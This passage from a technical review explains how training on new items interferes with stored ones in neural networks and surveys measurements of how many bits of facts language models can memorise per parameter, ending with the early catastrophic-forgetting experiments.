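The theorems on linear memories also assume that all the facts are available together. The Hebbian sum doesn't need this assumption, because adding the facts one at a time gives the same matrix in any order. But the fourfold gain of the best matrix depends on fitting all the facts jointly, and the theorems do not establish how much of that gain a network could keep if it were trained on the facts one at a time, using each only once.

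## The mathematics of interference between stored items

A simple formula gives the change in a network's answer to an old item after one small training step on a new item.

### One step of gradient descent

Let $f(x)$ be one output of the network for the input $x$, such as the score of one possible answer. Its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slope of that output for each weight. Now the network trains on a new item $x_{\text{new}}$, for which the output is too low by $e_{\text{new}}$. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ by

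$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,e_{\text{new}}\,\nabla f(x_{\text{new}})$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the weights change slightly, any output changes by approximately the sum of each weight's change times its slope. The output for an old item therefore moves by

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}})\approx\nabla f(x_{\text{old}})\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\;e_{\text{new}}\;\nabla f(x_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla f(x_{\text{new}})$$

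The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Interference is the product of the learning rate, the error on the new item and the inner product of the two gradients. If the two outputs depend on different weights, the inner product is zero and the old output does not change.

The formula omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which matter when a step is large enough to change the slopes. In extremely wide networks, the slopes can stay almost constant throughout training. Theorists call the table of inner products in that case the neural tangent kernel, and they use it to apply results about linear models to some neural networks.

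Learning a new item can reduce the loss on an old one. If the old item's output was also too low, an upward push brings it closer to its target. But if the old output was already exactly right, any change $\Delta f$ raises its loss by $\tfrac12(\Delta f)^2$, so halving the interference cuts the increase to a quarter.

### Overlapping keys

In a linear associative memory, the answer to a key $k$ is $Wk$. One training step on a new pair adds $\eta\,e_{\text{new}}k_{\text{new}}^\top$ to the matrix, where $e_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{new}}-Wk_{\text{new}}$ is the gap between the right answer and the present one. The answer to an old key changes by

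$$\Delta W\,k_{\text{old}}=\eta\;e_{\text{new}}\,(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}})$$

Here the inner product of the gradients reduces to the inner product of the keys, which is the cosine of the angle between them when the keys have length 1. The formula is exact in this case because the answer is linear in the weights.

Suppose the memory gives the correct answer (1, 0) to an old key, and its answer to a new key is off by (0, 1). With a learning rate of 1, a single step corrects the new answer but also changes the old one. The old answer becomes (1, 0.7) if the cosine between the keys is 0.7, and (1, 0.05) if the cosine is 0.05. The squared errors in the old answer are 0.49 and 0.0025, a ratio of 196.

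Neither step changes the decision if the only candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a cosine of 0.7, a second new fact that pushes the same way would change it, while with a cosine of 0.05 it would take 21 facts in total. If the pushes have random signs, they partly cancel, and about 400 of them at a cosine of 0.05 would produce a typical drift of 1. A smaller learning rate doesn't help if training continues until the new answer is right, because training then takes more steps and their effects on the old answer add up to the same total.

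In a deeper network, each layer contributes to the inner product the overlap of the activations entering the layer, as in the linear memory, multiplied by the overlap of the error signals coming back from the output. Two items with similar keys can therefore interfere very little if they affect the output through different directions.

### Superposition

Far more than $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along axis 1, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each is $1/d$ on average, so the typical cosine has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.05 in 400 dimensions. A cosine of 0.7 would practically never arise by chance there, so two keys that close probably belong to items that are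 similar in some way.

The probability that two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, so it is possible to keep every pair's cosine within $\pm\varepsilon$ as long as $N$ is below roughly $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$. For a cosine limit of 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

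*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person, that the network represents by a direction in its activation space.

Features stored along random directions in $d$ dimensions can be read reliably only if few are active at once. When $s$ features are active at full strength, their overlaps add noise of about $\sqrt{s/d}$ to the reading of any other feature. In 1,000 dimensions, ten active features produce noise of 0.1, and a thousand produce noise as large as the signal.

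Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of invented features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, with negative results set to zero. The networks represented more features when each was active less often. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

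A network can reduce its error by storing two features in opposite directions along one dimension. Suppose it stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the single number $x_1-x_2$. If only the first is active, the number is positive, and the network reconstructs both correctly because it sets the negative value for the second to zero. Errors occur only when both are active, so features that never occur together can share a dimension without error. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average squared error is $p^2/3$, compared with about $p/3$ if the network leaves one feature out. At $p=0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of about twenty.

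By the same reasoning, features that often occur together should get perpendicular directions, and in the experiments they usually did. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, since the experiments used ready-made features as inputs.

Sharing a dimension saves errors when the network reads its features, but it doesn't necessarily protect them during later training. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse a model in which each feature $i$ has its own trainable vector $\phi_i$ and each task reads the layer with its own vector $w$. Applied to the feature vectors, the gradient formula gives an inner product of

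$$(w_{\text{old}}\cdot w_{\text{new}})\,(a_{\text{old}}\cdot a_{\text{new}})$$

where $a$ lists the strengths of the features in an input. If the new task activates none of the old task's features, the second factor is zero, and the old vectors do not move, however much they overlap with the new ones. Masip and colleagues call this the best case. It requires separate reading vectors. If both tasks use the same one, training on the new task changes it, and the old output shifts in proportion to the overlap of the combined activations, which superposition makes non-zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, can also weaken features that the new task never uses.

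Masip and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of damage. If a feature's vector rotates, later layers can adjust and read it again. If it rotates towards another feature's vector, they argue, the network can no longer recover it cleanly, because a perfect linear reading requires perpendicular vectors. This requirement is too strict, since two vectors in a plane with a cosine of 0.7 can still be told apart exactly. The reading vector must be 1.4 times as long as it would be for perpendicular vectors, which amplifies any noise by the same factor. Greater overlap therefore makes a feature harder to read but does not by itself erase it.

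### Tasks in sequence

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyze a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ that learns a sequence of tasks. They assume that each task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, that a single weight vector of length at most 1 solves all the tasks, and that training on each task runs until the error is zero. Under these conditions, gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task.

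The simplest case has two tasks with one input each, both of length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. After the first task, the error on the second can be at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, because the more alike the inputs are, the more the first task has already taught about the second. Correcting that error changes the first answer by $c$ times as much. The squared error on the first task is therefore at most

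$$c^2(1-c^2)$$

At a cosine of 0.05 this is 0.0025, at 0.7 it is 0.25, and at 0.99 it is 0.02. It is largest at 45°, because dissimilar tasks hardly interfere and very similar ones leave little to correct. For tasks with many inputs, Evron and colleagues describe similarity by a set of angles between the two groups of inputs, and prove that forgetting is zero for all possible labels exactly when every angle is 0° or 90°.

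This benefit of high similarity does not extend to arbitrary facts, which can interfere severely when their keys are nearly identical. Suppose two keys have a cosine of 0.99 but have correct answers of +1 and −1. Learning the second moves the first answer from +1 to −0.97. A weight vector that gives both answers exists, but its length is about 14, which the theory's assumptions exclude.

Forgetting can be much worse in longer sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which each task is seen once and the final average error comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. Consecutive tasks are so similar that each brings the weights only slightly closer to the common solution, and training on the last task then undoes the learning from most of the earlier ones. Since one weight vector solves every task in the sequence, lack of capacity cannot be the cause of the forgetting.

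Revisiting the tasks reduces the error. If $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the average error after $k$ rounds, each training on one task, is at most $T^2/\sqrt k$. If the order is random, the expected error falls at least as fast as $1/k$, with a bound that does not depend on $T$. For two tasks separated by a single angle, repetition also changes the worst angle, from 45° to about 18° after five cycles, because nearly parallel tasks cause little forgetting at first but training on them approaches a joint solution very slowly.

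Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a similar peak in a nonlinear network. They trained a "student" network to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks, one after the other. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks. The student used the same hidden units throughout but a separate output layer for each task. Their theory assumes random inputs of very high dimension and a fresh example at every step, and it agreed closely with simulations at 10,000 dimensions. Forgetting was greatest when the cosine similarity between the teachers' weights was intermediate. The researchers suggest that the student can assign one unit to each teacher when the teachers' weights are perpendicular, and that partial similarity makes this separation harder.

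The amount of forgetting also depended on when it was measured. When the teachers were identical, the student forgot quickly at first and then recovered. The initial forgetting occurred because the student's new output layer had not yet learned the task, and its errors disturbed hidden units that were already correct. In simulations of much wider networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the hidden units and of the output weights separately. Forgetting had the lowest peak when the hidden units were perpendicular and the output weights identical, but in the long run the networks forgot least when the tasks were fully identical.

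In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) determined whether extra weights prevent forgetting in linear regression on two tasks. The second task keeps the first task's labels but applies a random rotation to a fraction $\alpha$ of the input dimensions. The analysis assumes that some weight vector solves the first task exactly, and it gives the expected forgetting for the least favourable data. In the table, 1 is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The table omits small corrections for a finite number of weights.

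| Share of dimensions the data occupy | Half scrambled ($\alpha=0.5$) | All scrambled ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 1% | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| Close to 0% | 0.0625 | 0 |

When all dimensions are scrambled, adding weights drives forgetting towards zero, because random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular, but when only half are scrambled, forgetting levels off at about 0.06. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions is scrambled, the cosine between an old input and its scrambled version is about $1-\alpha$, however many dimensions there are. After learning to output $y$ for the old input, the model therefore outputs $(1-\alpha)y$ for the scrambled one, an error of $\alpha y$. Correcting this error changes the output for the old input by $(1-\alpha)\alpha y$. The square of that change, $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2y^2$,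 is the limit that Goldfarb and colleagues derived, which is largest at $\alpha=0.5$.

The table also explains an apparent conflict with Evron and colleagues, who found that when the data fill most of the space, completely scrambled tasks, rather than half-scrambled ones, cause the most forgetting. A random rotation in a small space rarely makes inputs perpendicular. In two dimensions, it typically leaves them at around 45°, which is already the worst angle.

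Goldfarb and colleagues then trained networks with 400 units per hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, and shuffled a central square of pixels for each new task. Forgetting was greatest when the square covered between about a third and three quarters of the image. With only 20 units per layer, intermediate and complete shuffling caused roughly equal forgetting. These results broadly match the theory, although the theory covers only linear models and its measure of spare dimensions differs from a network's width.

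### Whether forgetting is inevitable

None of these results proves that a network has to forget. Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, argues that any finite network that learns tasks in sequence must do so. Let $D_1$ be the data of the first task, $\theta_k$ the weights after task $k$, and $C$ the capacity of the weights in bits. The mutual information $I(\theta_k;D_1)$ is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the first task. Each update uses only the current weights and the new data. If the tasks are independent, the new data contain nothing about the first task, so whatever the new weights reveal about it must have come through the old ones:

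$$I(\theta_K;D_1)\le\dots\le I(\theta_2;D_1)\le I(\theta_1;D_1)\le C$$

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. A photocopy of a photocopy can't be sharper than the first copy.

The inequality is sound, but it allows the information to stay constant. If the weights can hold a million bits and each task needs 1,000, a learner that writes each task into unused weights loses nothing until the 1,001st task. Cheng's corollary includes this condition, stating that if each task needs at least $R_{\min}$ bits, a network cannot perform better than chance on all $K$ tasks once $K>C/R_{\min}$. This is the counting bound on storage again, and it applies equally to a network trained on all the tasks at once.

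Cheng also states that a network with a fixed number of weights can never learn sequentially without forgetting. The proof again uses the condition $K>C/R_{\min}$, which is missing from the theorem's statement. Cheng illustrates the claim with a network of about 235,000 weights that learns the ten digits two at a time, and attributes its forgetting to exhausted capacity. Yet storing random labels for all 60,000 training images would take only about 200,000 bits, less than one bit per weight. In Cheng's own experiments, replay, which mixed stored examples into later training, raised the final accuracy from 18.7% to 85.9%.

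As Cheng acknowledges, replay breaks the chain of inequalities because the old data then affect the later weights directly. Information about the first task can then rise again. It can also rise if later tasks are related to the first, a case the independence assumption excludes. If the network generates its own practice examples and no old data enter the process, the chain still holds. Such examples can't add information about the first task, though they may help preserve what is there. The inequality also allows a recovery in accuracy like the one Palit and colleagues observed, since accuracy can rise without new information about the old task.

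In another theorem in the same paper, Cheng concludes that a network with no signal to adapt its weights to the current task must forget as much as one that retains only its latest task. The paper's own results contradict this. Forgetting was 97.1% with plain training, but without any such signal, replay reduced it to 12.5% and training the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs reduced it to 54.8%. The proof assumes that the weights must identify which task is in use, but one set of weights can serve several tasks, as in any classifier trained on all ten digits together. The algebra also contains an error. For five tasks, the last inequality derived in the proof gives only 66% of the maximum, and Cheng reaches 100% by invalidly dropping a negative term from a lower bound.

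## Capacity measured by training on random and invented data

The counting bound gives the maximum a network could hold, and the proofs about training cover only simplified models, so researchers have to train a full transformer and measure how much it holds.

Randomly generated data, such as arbitrary facts, are useful for measuring capacity because the experimenter knows exactly how much information they contain. They also have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. With ordinary text, nobody knows how many bits it contains beyond its general patterns. Experimenters usually train models of one size on larger and larger datasets. The number of stored bits rises with the size of the dataset and then levels off, and the measured capacity is that plateau divided by the number of parameters. The result is a lower bound on what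 the architecture can hold, because another training recipe might have found weights that store more.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each has a name (out of 160 million possible ones), a pronoun, a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study and an employer. A program draws all of these at random, so apart from the name a person amounts to

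$$\log_2(2\times67{,}200\times200\times300\times100\times263)\approx47.6\text{ bits}$$

where the factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, dates, cities, universities, subjects and employers. The program then writes the biography, with 50 sentence templates for each attribute and a new order of sentences every time. One appearance of a fact in the training text, in whatever wording, counts as one exposure.

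The conversion from loss to bits uses only the words that carry information. Let $L_{\text{name}}$ be the model's total loss, in bits, on a person's name, and $L_{\text{attr}}$ its total loss on the attributes. With $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

$$R=\frac{N\left[(\log_2 160{,}000{,}000-L_{\text{name}})+(47.6-L_{\text{attr}})\right]}{P}$$

A model's credit for the attributes is 47.6 bits minus its loss on them, so it gets 0 bits for random guessing, 37.6 for narrowing a person down to 1,000 equally likely combinations, and 47.6 for predicting the right combination with certainty. Names are scored separately because even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next. At best it gives each of the $N$ real names a probability of $1/N$, for which it gets $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/N)$ bits, or 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people. It gets no credit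 for predicting "was born on".

The data on ten million people thus contain about 516 million bits. A model with roughly 260 million parameters can store them, but training it for 1,000 exposures took eight and a half days on 64 GPUs.

After 1,000 exposures, the best models at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth and width, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li did not count embedding-table rows for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduces the parameter count of the smallest standard GPT-2 model from 124 million to 88 million. With the full count, 2 bits per parameter would become 1.4.

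The models were trained with 16-bit numbers, and their weights were then rounded. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, so the models stored about a quarter of the information that the counting bound allows for 8-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, although a model trained with low-precision weights from the start might lose less.

Architecture made little difference after 1,000 exposures. Two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, came close to the same 2 bits, and so did a GPT-2 without any feed-forward layers, so attention weights can store facts too. After 100 exposures, however, LLaMA and Mistral stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2, because their gated feed-forward layers are harder to train, and removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Extra computation doesn't seem to increase capacity. *Scaling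 Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test on transformers that run the same layers several times, and according to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the looping did not raise the capacity.

To test whether the models could use what they had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each one on questions about half of the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the other half. The models could retrieve most of the knowledge this way, and only those right at the capacity limit lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of 1.2. This depended on varying the wording of the biographies. When each biography always had the same text, the models stored nearly as many bits, but the researchers' earlier work had found that models trained on such data could answer almost none of the questions. A capacity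 in bits can therefore include information that a model cannot produce when asked.

### Repetition and redundant facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity using real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies, such as each company's founding date and legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on while still reproducing at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

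Capacity also grew with the number of epochs $E$, which are complete passes through the data:

$$C(E)=C^*-a\,e^{-bE}$$

The curve was nearly flat at about 1,000 epochs. As a check, the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than the fitted limit $C^*$, and it failed to memorise them all in 3,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs of training, the models could memorise hardly any facts accurately. They may still have stored partial knowledge, which the loss-based measure of Allen-Zhu and Li counts but the 95% criterion does not.

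Lu and colleagues also estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes, would take a trillion parameters. The estimate assumes 100 epochs of training, far too few to reach saturation, so it reflects the amount of training as much as a limit on storage.

Their other experiments tested whether redundant facts take up less room. A model with 41 million parameters learned to name a company's representative and to name the company from its representative. If it stored the link once, the reverse facts should have taken up almost no extra room. Instead, it memorised about the same share of facts as when the forward and reverse facts concerned different companies. The same happened with differences that can be calculated from stored numbers, such as the gap between two companies' longitudes. Learning one attribute helped the model memorise another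 only when both were closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

By contrast, new wordings of a fact in the same direction use very little capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, and the capacity for facts fell only slightly. Format matters more than wording. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) found that biographies and question-and-answer pairs about the same 15,000 invented people competed for capacity in models of 35 million parameters. The number of distinct bits in a text can therefore be a poor guide to how much capacity it will use.

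### Random sequences

The second widely cited figure comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues. They wanted a measure that works for any text, including text a model could partly predict without having seen it.

Their definition uses compression. A standard method called arithmetic coding can turn any text $x$ into about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that some model gives to the text. Now take two models, the trained one and a reference model that represents general knowledge of such data. The unintended memorisation of $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference model already saves:

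$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the text gives the value of 2^100 and the reference model can calculate it, the number already takes few bits to encode, so it adds little to the trained model's score. The maximum in the numerator prevents negative scores.

For random data, the reference is the uniform distribution. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. If the trained model gives one of these sequences a probability of $2^{-100}$, it has memorised 604 bits of it. The total across all sequences rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. The limit is a number of bits rather than a number of sequences. With 4,096 sequences of between 4 and 256 tokens, the total stored was always within about 4% of the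 information in the data or the model's predicted capacity, whichever was smaller.

The paper's capacity measurements used GPT-2-style models of about 80,000 to 20 million parameters. Its largest models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, served only to test a prediction about membership inference, the task of telling whether a given text was in the training data. With 16-bit numbers, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter across 16 combinations of depth and width, and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. A line fitted to the measurements gives 3.64, which is rounded to 3.6 in the abstract. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no data.

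One of the paper's captions gives a model of 6.86 million parameters a capacity of 23.9 MB. The unit must be a slip. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the model holds 24 million bits, which is 3 megabytes. A capacity of 23.9 megabytes would be 28 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits in which the computer stored each one. (The text also mentions totals of 3.56 to 3.65 million bits, which would be only about half a bit per parameter. Those digits look like bits per parameter as well.)

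Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token passages of web text with duplicates removed. As long as the text fitted, the models memorised more of it as the dataset grew. Once the text exceeded their capacity, memorisation fell and the models began to predict unseen passages better. Their predictions of unseen text were worst when the information in the dataset roughly equalled their capacity. One theory, the researchers write, is that models generalise because they can no longer store passages individually and have to share information between them.

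The models could continue every training passage correctly from its first 32 tokens when the training set was very small. With large training sets, they continued training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from predictable text. But a 20-million-parameter model trained on more text than it could store reproduced one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Of its 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The training data were mostly English, and patterns shared across passages help least with rare words.

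### Two bits or three and a half

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biographies in varied wording | Random sequences of tokens |
| What counts as stored | Names and attributes | Every token |
| Model size | 1 million to 500 million parameters | 80,000 to 20 million parameters |
| Exposures when the data just fill the model | 1,000 | 20,000 or more |
| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.5 |

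The exposures in the right-hand column follow from the length of training, a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. The number of exposures is the most obvious possible explanation. Capacity for biographies doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures and might increase somewhat further with more, although the curve of Lu and colleagues was already flat at 1,000. Repetition also mattered for the random sequences. In the largest dataset, of 8 million sequences, the model saw each sequence only about 256 times and stored little more than half as much as at the plateau.

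The tasks also differ in that every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, while a model trained on biographies must use some of its weights to recognise names made of several tokens and handle many sentence patterns, which the measure doesn't count. It is unclear how much capacity this takes, since neither experiment varied one factor at a time. Varied wording probably doesn't explain the difference in measured capacity, because biographies with fixed wording gave a slightly lower figure.

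Other measurements suggest that the constant depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that learned random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. The highest result was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, but training was short, and the result for several of the larger datasets was zero because no sequence had yet reached the threshold for being counted.

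For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two figures imply capacities of 14 billion and about 25 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but this relies on a rough estimate of how much knowledge a word contains and on extrapolating their trend to a model 14 times larger than any they trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to infer the size of models whose makers keep it secret.

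### Competition with other text

Real training sets mix useful facts with worthless text. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with worthless biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but its capacity for these biographies fell by a factor of 20. The worthless biographies must have slowed learning rather than taken up capacity, since the model learned almost nothing from them. With 1,000 exposures to each useful biography, capacity was only a factor of 1.3 lower than with 100 exposures and no worthless text.

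Two variations help to explain this. When the other seven eighths repeated the same 1,000 people, no capacity was lost. When each useful biography began with a special marker, comparable to "wikipedia.org" at the top of a page, capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. Presumably the model needs some sign of which names are worth storing when most names in the training data never recur.

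Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with real web text, from which a model can also learn a great deal. The share of facts a model memorised from the biographies rose abruptly as their proportion in the mix increased. A model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, including 1.28 million biographies. It could complete almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the tokens or less, but got 80% of them right at 40%. Model size had a similar threshold, with small models memorising almost nothing from the same mix and somewhat larger ones memorising most of the biographies.

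Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on data containing 20% biographies had learned almost none of them even after seeing each of the 320,000 people's biographies about 3,000 times, three times the number of exposures that filled Allen-Zhu and Li's models. If each biography holds about 47 bits, storing them all would take only roughly a tenth of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

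Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the return on each bit of capacity. Suppose that a fact makes up a share $f$ of the training data. Storing one more bit of it lowers the average loss by $f$. The model could instead use that bit for web text, which makes up a share $1-r$ of the data. If the loss on web text with $M$ bits of capacity is $F(M)$, the fact is worth storing only when

$$f>(1-r)\,|F'(M)|$$

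In language models, the loss usually falls as a power of model size $M$, $F(M)=C+AM^{-\alpha}$, so its slope shrinks as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing should shrink at the same rate. The change is abrupt because all the biographies are equally frequent, so they cross this threshold together.

To test this, the researchers varied how often 10,000 biographies appeared in training and measured the frequency below which models of different sizes failed to remember them. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted by the theory. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. However, the theory assumes that a model makes the best possible use of its capacity, so slow learning may also have contributed to the failures.

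A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. In the experiment with 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none. Gu and colleagues then removed half of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, and the model got 37% of the original set right. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was near zero again.

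The measured capacities are therefore a rough upper limit on what a model will retain of any one kind of material. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the memory available for random facts in a real language model is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up the space.

### A width that grows with the logarithm

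Basareh and colleagues, in their paper of October 2026, challenge the finding that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. For each of 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that got every single one right. Each training step used the whole set, for up to 40,000 exposures per fact, and an automatic search tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. The required width was close to

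$$d=2.76\ln(N+80.6)-10.1$$

which rises from about 3 to about 19 over this range. A statistical test rejected a power law, although only the largest sets separate the two. Up to 6,240 facts, a power law fits acceptably too.

The result depended on the tuning. When the search covered only the learning rate and the batch size, the required width grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$, so the number of weights outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues conclude that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little, and that large language models may be able to hold substantially more than those studies suggest.

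Basareh and colleagues' count of all the parameters, including the embedding table, does not support the second part. For the largest set, with 16,640 entities and 3 relations, the table has about 316,000 weights at a width of 19, and the rest of the network has 4,617. Each fact specifies one of 16,640 entities, so the set contains about 700,000 bits, or 2.18 per parameter. They report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets and 0.72 to 1.80 for the smaller ones. These results are at or below the bottom of the range of 2 to 4 bits.

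The logarithm and the older linear law are compatible. The table has one row for every three facts, and the length of each row grows as $\log N$, so the total number of weights grows roughly as $N\log N$. The information in the facts also grows as $N\log N$, because the list of entities each answer is drawn from gets longer as $N$ grows.

In another experiment, they tested what happens when the table can't grow. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but shrank the vocabulary 48-fold, going from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting every parameter, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first arrangement and about 1.8 in the last, even though three quarters of the last model's parameters were outside the table. At a width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 increased the largest memorisable set from 730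 facts to 4,850, which is less than proportional to the number of layers but is again about 2 bits per parameter.

A possible exception is OLMo-3, a newer architecture that memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, where GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3 stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it used a single embedding table for input and output, as the GPT-2 models did, or 2.7 if it used two separate tables.

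Extra repetition alone is unlikely to explain why random sequences gave 3.5 bits per parameter rather than 2, since the GPT-2 models of Basareh and colleagues stayed near 2 bits even with up to 40,000 exposures. However, Basareh and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a model as a failure if it gave a single wrong answer.

Better tuning did change the result for redundant facts. When every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, the fully tuned models needed less width than they did for unrelated facts in every set of 360 or more facts. This advantage disappeared with the limited search. Lu and colleagues' models may therefore have failed to save space on reversed facts partly because of how they were trained.

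## Experiments in sequential training that isolate the causes of forgetting

### The founding experiments

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems in which one of the numbers added is 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 problems in which one of the numbers added is 2. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the second. It fell to 1% after five more rounds and to 0% by the fifteenth.

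People forget more gradually than networks do. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn new partners for the same nonsense syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs slowly. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After an amount of practice that left the volunteers remembering about half of the old pairs, the network remembered almost none. Yet when it was trained on both lists together, it learned every pair easily, so it had enough weights for both.

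Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and some got worse. Both studies tested only whether a network still produced the old output, so they could not show whether the old learning had been erased or had only become inaccessible.

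McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suspected that forgetting was caused by the single set of shared weights, which also allows such networks to generalise. French attributed it mainly to overlap between the internal representations of old and new items. McCloskey and Cohen had also tried to reduce forgetting by changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, with little success. French describes a more hopeful result from the early 1990s, in which a network pretrained on random samples from a very regular domain could learn new examples from it without catastrophic interference. Language models have had a great deal of such pretraining and still forget, so researchers have tested the effects of capacity, learning rate and overlap again in them.

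### Leftover capacity

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) further trained two 6-million-parameter transformers on Spanish. One had been pretrained on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter), which is close to the usual recommendation for making the best use of a given amount of computation. The other had been pretrained on 100 billion tokens (17,000 per parameter). If pretraining gradually uses up a model's capacity, the second model should have had much less room for Spanish.

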